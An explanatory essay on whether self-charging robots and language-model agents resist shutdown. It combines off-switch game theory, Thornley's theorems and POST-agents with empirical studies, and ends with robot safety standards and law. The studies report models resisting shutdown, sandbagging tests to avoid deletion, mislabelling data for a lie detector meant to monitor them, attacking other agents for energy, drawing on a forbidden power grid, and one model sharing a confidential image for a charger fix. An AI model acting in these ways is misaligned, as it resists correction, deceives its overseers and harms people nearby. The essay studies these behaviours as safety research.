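Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a positive reason to leave the switch alone, and found one in uncertainty. In their game, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. The robot's aim is to do what is good for the person, but it doesn't know U. It has three options:

1. It can act at once, without giving the person a chance to intervene. This is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the robot considers possible.
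2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can announce the action and wait. A person who knows U and chooses well will allow the action if U is positive and switch the robot off if it is negative. The result is worth U or 0, whichever is larger, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)].

For any value of U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. Waiting is therefore never worse than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

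Suppose the robot assigns a 60% chance to U being +10 and a 40% chance to U being −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person stops the action if U is −20.

But people make mistakes, and if the person makes the wrong choice with probability ε, the robot gets the +10 less often and sometimes gets the −20. Waiting is then worth 0.6(1 − ε) × 10 − 0.4ε × 20, or 6 − 14ε. This beats switching off only if ε is below 3/7, about 43%.

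That is a generous margin, but it shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident.

| Robot's confidence that U is +10 rather than −20 | Acting at once | Waiting | Waiting is best if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14ε | 43% of the time |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11ε | 18% of the time |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1ε | 2% of the time |

In the last two rows, a robot that considers the person too unreliable bypasses the switch and acts. Sometimes this is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. But bypassing the switch is dangerous when the robot is 99% confident and wrong.

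A fixed error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which favours waiting in the cases that matter most. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops their specific assumptions about beliefs and errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Making the robot as uncertain as possible would make it less useful. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated robots serving customers with different tastes, the robots that were less certain than the evidence warranted had a stronger incentive to wait but produced less value. The loss was steeper when the robots had more actions to choose from.

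The game also assumes that the person knows enough to judge the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models cases in which the person and the robot each have information the other lacks. For example, a humanoid might be holding up a broken shelf with a worker underneath. A manager who can see only that the robot has left its post might reasonably press the off button. Even a robot that shares all the manager's aims would then have reason to resist being switched off and keep holding the shelf.

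### When "off" does not stay off

In the game, once the person decides to switch the robot off, it stays off and the payoff is 0. This assumption fails if the robot can recharge or restart itself.

The simplest case involves no choice by the robot. Suppose that after a stop it reboots by routine with probability r and carries on with its list of jobs. In the 60% example, the off switch then gives the person an outcome worth 6 − 8r instead of 6. If the robot always reboots, the outcome is worth −2, the same as if it had never waited, because the stop only delays the bad action.

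Now suppose the robot can decide whether to restart. If it treats the person's decision to press the button as evidence about the action, it should restart only if the action's average value is still positive. If the person errs 10% of the time, a press lowers the first robot's confidence that the action is good from 90% to 50%. The action is then worth −5 on average, so the robot stays off. The robot that began 99% confident is still about 92% confident after a press. The action is then worth 7.5 on average, so this robot restarts and acts.

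In the original game, the first of these robots would have waited and the second would have bypassed the switch. The two decisions depend on the same calculation, so being able to restart gives a robot more chances to disobey but no new reason to. A robot that keeps its computer running on a trickle of charge can collect new evidence and run the calculation again, which a robot without power can't do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note a related gap in their model, in which the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. With other sources, a robot might have reason to disable the switch, learn more, and then decide whether to act.

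Shutdowns caused by running out of power are a bigger problem for this approach. A robot in the game accepts being switched off because it learns something about U when a person presses the button. It learns nothing about U from a flat battery, since batteries run down whether the robot is doing good or harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about lightning, which can also stop a robot but carries no information about what people want.

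The robot may not be able to tell when people have locked the charging room on purpose. Suppose the robot that is 90% confident finds the door locked and believes that one locked door in ten is a deliberate attempt to stop it. Its work is worth −20 if the lock is deliberate and 7 on average if it isn't, so carrying on is worth 0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 20 = 4.3, and it should look for another socket. A robot that would obey the button without hesitation may therefore work around a locked door unless somebody tells it what the lock is for.

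### Learning from interruptions

The robots in the off-switch game reason about the switch, but many real robots learn by trial and error, and these can learn to avoid being stopped without any reasoning. If workers stop a robot every time it enters aisle seven, it gets less reward there and learns to avoid the aisle. If one supervisor stops it more often than the others, it may learn to keep away from that supervisor.

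Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong addressed this in 2016 with what they called safe interruptibility. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' summary, Orseau and Armstrong treat a button press as an interruption that forces the agent to follow a different policy for a while. They show that, within limits on how often people interrupt, "off-policy" learning methods still arrive at the behaviour that would have been best without any interruptions. These methods can learn the value of one way of acting while the robot follows another, so the robot can estimate how much aisle seven is worth without interventions even if people often intervene.

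A robot that charges itself should learn from a flat battery in training to recharge sooner, but it should not learn to avoid the off button when somebody presses it. If the training records label these similar events simply as a loss of power, the robot may learn to avoid both. Safe interruptibility also deals only with what a robot learns from being interrupted. An agent that can work out that a shutdown would prevent its future work would still have a motive to resist.

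### Thornley's theorems

Thornley proves which assumptions give an agent a motive to resist shutdown. The task is to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In the basic set-up, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and its choice affects only the probability of a press. The agent "prefers" an outcome if it reliably chooses that outcome, whatever is or isn't going on inside the agent.

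Under the first theorem, an agent that prefers to keep running will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, and one that prefers to be shut down will try to get it pressed. This holds if the agent thinks at least one step ahead, has consistent preferences, likes better odds of getting what it prefers, and doesn't mind the act of tampering with the button.

An agent could avoid this result by having no preference about when it shuts down. The second theorem shows that this is rarely possible if the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or rates them exactly equal. Thornley imagines an agent whose job is to discover facts. It can discover from zero to five facts in either a short run or a long one, which makes 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run. Since the agent always prefers more facts in a run of a given length,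 each short run can be exactly as good as at most one long run. The agent can therefore lack a preference in at most six pairs, and in the other 30 or more it has a reason to press the button or prevent it from being pressed.

The third theorem shows that such an agent will tamper even when it has to give something up to do so. Suppose it is patient enough to prefer 101 facts tomorrow to 50 today. If it expects to be shut down after today, and could prevent this by spending all of today on the problem, it will give up today's 50 facts. More patient agents will give up more.

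This result applies directly to robots that plan their own charging. Each time a robot goes to the charger, it gives up some work now so it can do more later, so a robot that makes the trip by choice already has the patience the theorem requires. A designer could make the robot less patient, but that would also make it worse at deciding when to charge.

Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the most obvious remedy, which is to train the robot to dislike tampering with its shutdown button. The robot might learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering that came up in training, and a capable agent has many others, such as misleading people, making a decoy button or getting another agent to block the real one. Or the dislike might be general but too weak to outweigh a big enough opportunity.

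Thorstad thinks this leaves out the request to shut down. His dog prefers to eat the things it finds on walks, but drops them when told to. An AI system might prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when asked, because the request suggests that continuing would do harm or because the system gives weight to what people want. Such a system would be far from indifferent to tampering after a request, so the first theorem would no longer apply.

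Thorstad and Thornley mainly disagree about what ordinary training produces. Thorstad thinks an AI system that doesn't always do what people want is still far from one that ignores an emphatic warning of catastrophe. Thornley wants a safeguard that works even if training has gone wrong in ways nobody can detect. For a robot in daily use, Thorstad's optimism seems reasonable when a request to shut down is clear and comes with a reason. It applies less to a locked charging room, where the robot has no request to respond to.

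### Agents that seek shutdown, and agents that don't mind

If preferences about shutdown are hard to avoid, designers could choose the safer one, a preference for being shut down. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson have argued for this kind of "shutdown-seeking AI". *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an extreme version from a 2016 paper by Martin and colleagues. Every state has a negative reward except shutdown, where the reward is zero, so the agent shuts itself down as soon as it can. This is fairly safe, but the agent does no work for its owner.

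To get work out of such an agent, people would have to control when it shuts down and make it earn shutdown by working. That might be possible for a program on a server, but it is harder with a robot that runs on a battery, because the robot can shut down by standing still until the battery is empty. It would also have a strong reason not to recharge.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes giving agents incomplete preferences instead. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is one possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. A POST-agent prefers a four-hour run in which it moves 40 crates to a four-hour run in which it moves 30. It has no preference between a four-hour run and an eight-hour run, however many crates it moves in either, and chooses between them at random.

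People have similar gaps in their preferences, though such gaps may sound incoherent. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still do so after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they always prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Thornley proves that POST, with some further conditions, implies a property called Neutrality+. Roughly, an agent with this property does the best it can while ignoring any effect of its choices on how long it will run. It behaves like a person who is certain that nothing they do can change the date of their death.

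*Towards shutdownable agents*, by Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues (2026), tests a way of training this. The agent plays the same small game many times and gets less reward whenever it repeats a run length it has already chosen, so it learns to vary the length at random. The researchers trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then gave them new problems in which they could delay their shutdown, but doing so would lower their score at any given run length. The average probability of choosing delay fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The share of problems in which delay was the most likely choice fell from more than half to 1% or less for both. The problems were written multiple-choice questions, so the results are only early evidence about how a robot would behave.

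Thorstad objects that the method gives up too much performance. In one of the training games, an agent collects coins on a grid and can step on a button that gives it more time. A fully neutral agent steps on the button in only half of its games, even if the extra time would let it collect many more coins. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss, because it compares the agent only with others that run for the same length of time.

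*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this approach with the off-switch game. The robot tries to satisfy human preferences that it has to infer. One requirement is that preferences about whether the robot shuts down and preferences about the rest of the outcome should not depend on each other.

### Would such a robot bother to recharge?

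A charging station gives a robot more time, much like the button in Thorstad's example. Whether a POST-agent would use the station depends on whether a flat battery counts as a shutdown.

Suppose a robot moves ten crates an hour and its battery lasts four hours. It can work straight through, moving 40 crates before the battery runs out. Or it can work for three hours, spend an hour charging and work for four more, moving 70 crates in eight hours.

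If a flat battery counts as a shutdown, working straight through and stopping to charge lead to runs of different lengths, so the robot has no preference between them. In a simple world where it knows what will happen, it would choose at random, and its owner would find it flat about half the time. In a real warehouse it would run flat more often, because a robot that satisfies Neutrality+ compares the plans as if it couldn't affect how long it will run. If the run ends after four hours, working straight through gives 40 crates and charging gives 30. If the run lasts eight hours, perhaps because a worker changes the battery, working straight through gives 80 and charging gives 70. Charging gives ten fewer crates in both cases, so the robot never chooses it.

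One exception is when a low battery weakens the motors, because charging can then improve the robot's overall performance within a run of a given length. Cullen and colleagues included a comparable check, in which delaying shutdown also improved the score for every run length. Qwen correctly favoured the delay, but Llama became reluctant to choose it. A robot that learned as Llama did might fail to charge even when charging would improve its work.

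The designer could instead count only the button as a shutdown and treat a flat battery as a pause. The robot then has a good reason to charge. If somebody presses the button after four hours, working straight through still yields more crates, 40 against 30. But if nobody presses it for eight hours, the robot that worked straight through stands idle for the last four and ends with 40 crates, against 70 for the one that charged. If w is the weight the robot gives to the longer run, charging yields 30 + 40w crates on average, which is more than the 40 from working straight through whenever w is above 1/4.

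This robot is useful but has no reason to interfere with the button. It does have a reason to get around a locked charging room, because without charge it would move fewer crates in a run of the same length. If using another socket took an extra hour, the robot would move 60 crates in eight hours instead of 70, so going there would be worth 30 + 30w. It would make the detour whenever w is above 1/3.

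Having no preference about how long it runs therefore can't make a robot both recharge itself and accept going flat when people cut off its supply, because the motive that sends it to its dock also sends it to another socket. A designer who wants the robot to recharge but not to get around a cutoff has to use another method, such as leaving charging to a separate routine that uses only the owner's dock, or training the robot to treat a locked dock as an order to stop.

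## What have tests shown about AI-run robots facing an empty battery or a shutdown?

Theorists can write down an agent's goals and work out what it will do, but nobody can yet do that with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Finding out how a robot run by one behaves on a low battery therefore requires a test. Andon Labs, a company that gives language models real jobs such as running vending machines, has come closest to running one.

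### A robot that could not dock

In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner, and asked them to deliver butter. The model chooses actions from a list rather than driving the motors itself. The actions include moving a set distance, taking a photo, checking the battery, docking, and messaging a person.

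During early development, a robot's battery ran low and its charging dock malfunctioned. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, which was controlling the robot, kept receiving the same instruction to redock. At first it responded sensibly, reporting that docking had timed out with the battery at 19% and recommending that a person check whether the dock was visible and had power. After more than twenty failures, it was producing pages of jokes and mock error messages, including a musical about docking and a call for a robot exorcism.

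Sharrock and colleagues were concerned at first, but they couldn't reproduce the behavior in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt. The dock was also the only power source in the robot's list of actions, so the incident can't show what a model would do if it had another one. The practical problem was that the jokes obscured the useful message that somebody should look at the dock.

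Andon Labs then created similar pressure on purpose. The researchers let the battery run low, made the charger appear broken, and offered to fix it if the model did something it shouldn't. In one case, they asked for a picture of an open laptop at an empty desk. The screen showed a document, clearly marked confidential, about employees losing their jobs.

Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture. Sharrock and colleagues caution that the model may not have understood that the document was confidential. Its message said the screen showed what looked like an email inbox. OpenAI's GPT-5 refused to share what was on the screen but revealed where the laptop was.

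Neither result is good evidence that a model will trade secrets for power. It was reasonable for GPT-5 to give the location, because a person had offered to come and close the laptop. GPT-5 also said it would then go to the dock to recharge, which would be odd if it thought the charger was broken. Sharrock and colleagues ran each delivery task five times per model, but they don't say how many times they ran this test. They also describe no comparison with a full battery, so nobody can tell whether the low battery made any difference.

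These 2025 models were clumsy. The best completed 40% of the delivery tasks, compared with 95% for people steering the same robot, and the robot sometimes drove off the edge of a staircase. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) found that newer models are much better at directing robots, especially when a separate controller handles the walking. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the battery test with the newer models.

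### Ambiguous instructions or self-preservation?

Researchers have tested shutdown commands more than empty batteries. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a model controlling a robot dog on patrol interfered with its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. When its instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it interfered less often, but still sometimes did so in simulation. With only ten physical trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, but the trials do show that the behaviour can carry over from a computer to a physical robot.

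Palisade had already reported such resistance in a purely virtual test, and a team at Google DeepMind investigated the cause. In the test, a model works through maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, it receives a warning that requesting the next problem will shut the machine down, which would stop it from submitting its answers. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports results for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1,000 runs of each version.

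| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which it accepted shutdown at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but shutdown comes only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

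Google DeepMind concludes that the model had two conflicting instructions and that it was unclear which took priority. When the model failed to comply despite the advance warning, its written reasoning was about finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89% of those failures, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time once the instructions were clear, in 500 runs per version. If the models valued their own survival, the threat to wipe and replace them should have brought back some of the resistance.

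The 7% in the first row makes the original behaviour look worse than it was, because the researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even a brief look around first. Gemini also sometimes gave no command, treating that as the way to accept a shutdown. The clearer instructions therefore told Gemini how to comply as well as what to prioritise.

Palisade's own attempts at clearer wording, including one that put shutdown above "literally any other instruction", worked less well. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that clearer instructions reduced the resistance but often didn't end it in OpenAI's models. When the DeepMind team tried Palisade's wordings, it also found them less effective than its own. These results fit the explanation that models are sensitive to phrasing, which is a concern because a supervisor shouting an order at a robot won't have tested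 the wording extensively.

A reader of the DeepMind post objected that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is what the theory of instrumental goals predicts, and that a model may still have this motive even when an instruction outweighs it. One of the researchers replied that a model may avoid shutdown because it interferes with a particular task, without having any general tendency to protect itself. The researcher considered this narrower motive enough to explain the results.

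The reply seems right about what the experiment shows. But a robot at work nearly always has an unfinished job, so the narrower motive could cause trouble on almost any shift.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

An AI system that resists being stopped may have misread its instructions, or it may be protecting its task or itself. To find out which, researchers need to vary one possible cause at a time and see whether the behaviour changes.

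In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya describe a test in which apparent self-preservation nearly vanished when they made their intent clearer. They first told the model DeepSeek R1 that if it scored above 50% on an arithmetic test, its developers would make it unlearn skills instead of releasing it. R1 could score nearly 100%, but it scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. These instructions could also be read as a request to do badly. After the clarification, the share of runs with such low scores fell to about 4% for R1 and from 32% to zero for o3.

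Newer tests suggest that this doesn't explain everything. For *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 142 scenarios in which a simulated person leaves an AI agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down or hand its work to a replacement. Across 15 models, the agents acted to protect themselves in 26% of runs. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This broad count includes agents that protested and then complied, and agents that handed the decision back to the person.

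The most useful part of the study is a set of paired scenarios in which the decision is the same but the cost falls on somebody or something else:

- Agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5% when the score had no consequences.
- Agents helping to train a lie detector mislabelled deceptive transcripts in 21% of runs when the detector would monitor them, and in 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee.
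- A coding agent resisted deleting its own memory in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory also held a clinic's only copy of some notes.
- Agents tried to save an ordinary tool from a cost cut at least as often as they tried to save themselves, 64% against 51%.

The first two comparisons are evidence of some self-preservation, since agents resisted more when they themselves stood to lose. In the other two, agents resisted for reasons that had little to do with their own survival. Both behaviours seem to be real, and they need different remedies. When Zhang and colleagues replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode, the share of runs in which agents cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which they cited the task stayed at 12%. A flat battery is more like a pause than a deletion, so a robot may have less reason to resist it than being scrapped.

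Agents resisted most often, in 69% of runs, when the decision was to give up access or computing power, the study's closest equivalent to a robot losing its power supply. In self-protective runs, the agent blocked the unwelcome step 82% of the time when it had to carry out the step itself, compared with less than half the time when the step would happen unless it interfered. Agents that had to carry out the step often blocked it by promising to act and never doing so.

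Researchers could test a robot directly by switching off its dock and leaving another socket within reach that it isn't supposed to use, but no published test seems to have done this. If the robot stops going to the socket once it is told that the dock is off on purpose, unclear instructions were probably to blame. If it stops once its work is finished, it was protecting the task. If it still goes to the socket with clear instructions and no work left, and tries harder to charge its own battery than another robot's, self-preservation becomes the best explanation.

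### Simulated agents that run out of energy

Two 2025 studies gave language models a shrinking energy supply, but only in simulation. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, adapted Sugarscape, a computer model from the 1990s in which simple agents gather food on a grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy when it moves and 1 when it stays still. It gains 50 units when it reaches an energy source and dies if its energy runs out. Agents can also share energy, or kill one another to take it. The agents receive these rules but no instruction to survive.

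In the harshest version, two agents start next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy source. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. When Masumori and Ikegami told the agent in an added sentence that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%, Flash's fell to zero and Pro's stayed at 50%.

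Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's drop as a sign that its attacks may reflect a genuine survival instinct rather than game-playing. This is weak evidence. All the rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition, and with so few trials a difference as large as GPT-4o's would arise by chance about one time in 12. The instructions also mention killing other agents as a way to get energy, and the world offers no other way, so a model that simply continued the story would often attack.

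In another experiment, researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone and warned them that stepping into it would soon kill them. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always obeyed when the path was safe, but in only a third of trials when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time. On the poisoned path, these three got only about half as far as on the safe one, so they probably died before reaching the treasure. The agents that refused to go may therefore have sensibly judged that the task was impossible.

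In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) tested whether agents would harm people to get power. Four copies of a model had to survive for 13 turns, each using one unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery or take 10 units at a time from a forbidden grid that supplied hospitals and homes. When power was scarce, all four could survive if each drew 2.5 units from the battery. In the other versions, they started with enough to survive without drawing any.

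The 11 models behaved very differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never used the grid. Qwen-2.5-72B used it about 31 times out of 52 chances per run when power was scarce, and about 20 times when it had no need to. Scarcity increased this model's use of the grid, but most of that use can't have been a response to the threat of running out. Some of the models that left the grid alone had survival rates below 50%, so they kept to the rule even when this meant running out of power. The instructions made survival the goal, so the study measures how well models obey a prohibition that conflicts with an assigned goal, rather than whether they have a survival drive of their own.

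### From text to the factory floor

In ordinary work, models that get a clear order to stop usually obey it. For *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted 63,000 shutdown requests into records of programming and other computer tasks and gave seven recent models a way to check that each request was genuine. The models failed to stop in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the kind of task, and the worst model on the worst set of tasks failed in 11.7%. These rates are far lower than in *SurvAIval*, probably because the requests were explicit and rarely threatened the agent with anything worse than stopping.

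Models did worse when they couldn't check who was asking them to stop. On one set of tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5 went from always stopping to ignoring 23% of requests. Other models stopped too easily. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 fake requests that Biyani and colleagues had hidden in files. A spoken order in a noisy factory is also hard to verify, but a robot that stops too readily is usually the better choice there, because a false stop loses some production while ignoring a real order may injure somebody.

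It is unclear how well these rates apply to factory robots. Sharrock and colleagues report that companies such as Figure use a language model for planning and a separate model for movement, and that the planners are much smaller than the best chatbots. Figure's planner had 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A small planner may be worse at finding ways around a shutdown, but it may also be worse at understanding an unusual order.

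Robot makers also train these planners further, which could change how they respond to a stop. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built thousands of ordinary-looking training sets that produced unwanted behaviour. The behaviours they targeted included resistance to shutdown. Machine learning researchers who read samples of the data predicted the side effects only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues searched for these sets deliberately, so the study doesn't show how often a robot maker would create one by accident. Still, because ordinary-looking data can have such effects, a manufacturer should test the finished robot rather than rely on results for the original model.

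A planner is also limited by the controls it has. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot directly takes about 83 commands a second, while current language models manage fewer than one. A planner that can only assign jobs and destinations has few ways to interfere with an emergency stop, and none if the stop is hardwired to cut the motors without going through the planner. But planners do make slow, high-level decisions such as where to charge, so a planner may also decide how the robot responds to a locked charging room.

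## What do safety standards and laws require of a robot that powers itself?

A company that puts a humanoid in its factory has to follow safety rules. Some are laws, and others are standards that committees of engineers write and companies adopt because customers, insurers or regulators expect it. Many of these rules date from a time when an industrial machine stood in one place or had a driver, and somebody could stop it for good by pulling a plug.

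### Standards for robots that can fall over

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers its installation in a workplace. New editions of both came out in 2025. Part 1 applies only in industrial settings (ISO, 2025), so it doesn't cover a robot in a shop or a home. It also doesn't cover robots made before the new edition came out. It treats the robot as an incomplete machine, presumably because an arm can't do a job until somebody fits a tool and programs it.

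Another standard, ISO 13850, covers emergency stops on all kinds of machinery. It requires a category 0 or category 1 stop. Both leave the motors without power, so a humanoid will fall unless it sits or lies down first.

Standards writers know about this gap. A proposal for a new standard, published by the British standards body BSI, points out that ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance, and the one for service robots doesn't cover factories. ISO is drafting a general standard for industrial mobile robots, but it also excludes balancing robots. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists a three-part standard for industrial mobile robots, R15.08. Its third part, on what users must do, dates from 2026.

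| Standard | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 | Industrial robots, but not the risks of moving around | New edition in 2025 |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks, except those that balance | Published |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots outside industry | Published |
| ISO's general standard for industrial mobile robots | Robots that travel on the ground, except trucks and robots that balance | Working draft in June 2026 |
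| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance | Committee draft in June 2026 |

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. It covers robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO defines as those that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Under this definition, losing power is itself a hazard. The draft would cover a Digit in a warehouse, but not one in a supermarket or a robot that an operator steers the whole time. ISO's summary of the draft mentions neither charging nor battery changes. In June 2026 the draft still needed a public consultation and a vote, though makers were already selling humanoids to factories.

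### Cutting off the energy during repairs

US law is stricter about energy when people repair a machine. Under the lockout/tagout rule (*29 CFR 1910.147*), a technician must first isolate the machine from its energy source so that it can't start up while somebody's hands are inside. The technician must use a mechanical device that physically blocks the energy, such as a manual circuit breaker or a disconnect switch. Push buttons and other control circuits don't count, so pressing the emergency stop on a Digit would not be enough.

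The rule works well for a machine that gets its power through a cable from the wall. Walker S2, the humanoid that changes its own batteries, carries two packs. Locking it out would go roughly like this:

1. The technician gets the robot to sit or lie down, or hangs it from a hoist, so that it can't fall.
2. The technician takes out both packs, since the robot can run on either one.
3. The technician locks the battery bay, or locks the packs away, and attaches a tag.
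4. The technician drains any energy left in the electronics and supports any limb that could drop. The rule extends to energy stored in the machine itself, as the law firm Jackson Lewis notes.
5. The technician tries to start the robot, to check that it really has no power.

The third step, fitting a lock, is awkward on a battery-swapping robot. A padlock fits easily on a wall switch, but the robot's designers want its packs to slide in and out as freely as possible. The lock is there mainly to stop a colleague from restoring the power without realising that somebody is working on the machine, and in a fleet that handles its own batteries, another robot could restore it.

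The rule exempts equipment with a cord and plug if unplugging it removes the danger and the technician keeps hold of the plug. This doesn't help with a robot that carries its own battery, because unplugging the dock leaves the battery charged.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has considered relaxing the rule. In *The Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout)* (2019), it asked for evidence on when control circuits might be as safe as mechanical isolation, and raised the possibility of changes for new kinds of robot. Jackson Lewis observed, 33 years after OSHA adopted the rule, that mobile robots had complicated it. Accepting control circuits would make repairs quicker, but the technician would then be relying on the robot's own electronics to keep it off, rather than on a physical break in the power supply.

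Lockout also matters less as robots do more of their own maintenance. OSHA (2019) limits the rule to servicing and maintenance and, with some exceptions, leaves normal production to other rules. The rule exists to protect employees, so it presumably doesn't apply when Walker S2 changes its own battery with nobody nearby. But it requires newly installed equipment to have isolating devices that accept a lock, so robots should still have a way to cut their power as long as people service them.

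### Stopping and charging under EU law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, deals with self-charging directly. It applies from January 20, 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. Companies may keep selling machines that entered the market under the old directive before that date.

The regulation covers most machinery, including "autonomous mobile machinery", which can travel and work without an operator's constant involvement. It excludes machines built for the military or the police, research machines for temporary use in laboratories, and household appliances covered by certain other EU laws. It also excludes ships and most aircraft, so it mostly does not cover solar aircraft and wind-driven boats, which come closest to running solely on energy from their surroundings.

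The regulation's general rules on stopping could accommodate a humanoid. After a normal stop, the power to the motors must go off, but the regulation also allows an "operational stop" with the power on, as long as something monitors whether the machine stays stopped. A humanoid standing still between jobs would fit that description. An emergency stop must work in every operating mode and halt the machine as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". It may trigger "safeguard movements", which could include sitting down.

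However, the regulation exempts the travelling function of mobile machinery from these rules, which for a humanoid presumably means walking. The manufacturer must instead make sure the machine can slow down, stop and stay still safely under every load, speed and slope it is designed for. Sun, Pan and colleagues worked on a similar problem when they trained a network to predict whether a humanoid could survive a stop. A manufacturer that relied on such a network for safety might need an outside body to assess it, because the regulation has a special procedure for safety functions that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". It isn't clear that a network counts as self-evolving if it stops learning before the robot leaves the factory.

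Under the regulation, a loss of power must not create a hazard. When the supply fails or comes back, the machine must not start unexpectedly or drop what it is holding. A humanoid would therefore have to put down its load and sit before its battery ran out, so letting the battery run down would be a much safer way to stop it for anyone nearby. But the regulation does not require the battery to run out. A machine in automatic mode may also restart by itself after a stoppage if this causes no danger, so a robot with a dead battery could go back to work once another robot had changed the battery. After an emergency stop, somebody must release the emergency stop device before the machine can restart, and releasing it must not itself trigger the restart.

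The rule on automatic charging requires the manufacturer to prevent injuries from moving parts and electrical hazards, including collisions with people or other machines on the robot's way to the charging station. A general requirement for all machinery covers fire. The regulation doesn't limit which chargers a robot may use or how often it may recharge, and it doesn't require anyone to be present. It does require an easily reachable device for disconnecting the battery. On a robot with two battery packs, that ought to mean disconnecting both.

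Another provision applies to the robot that finds its charging room locked. If a machine has some autonomy and its behaviour can evolve, its control system must not make it act beyond its "defined task and movement space". A robot that left its work area to find another socket would break this rule. If the socket were inside the area, the manufacturer could comply by excluding unauthorised charging from the robot's defined task, but the regulation doesn't require this.

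The regulation also comes close to requiring corrigibility. It must be possible "at all times" to correct such a machine to keep it safe, and nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once somebody has given the command. The second requirement would rule out a robot that ignored its stop button. It would not obviously rule out one that had learned to avoid the supervisor who carries the button, because the requirement applies only after the command has been given, and this robot would prevent the supervisor from giving it. Engineers can test whether a stop button works, but they would have trouble certifying that a robot does not tend to avoid it.

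### When a robot repairs or changes itself

EU law somewhat encourages manufacturers to make robots less dependent on people. The Machinery Regulation requires them to limit the need for operators to intervene and, on automated machinery, to make frequently replaced parts easy and safe to remove. Both requirements protect workers, who are more likely to be hurt when they reach into a machine. But a robot forearm that a technician can detach quickly is also easier for another robot to detach. A regulator who wanted robots to keep needing human help would have to weigh that goal against the injuries it might cause.

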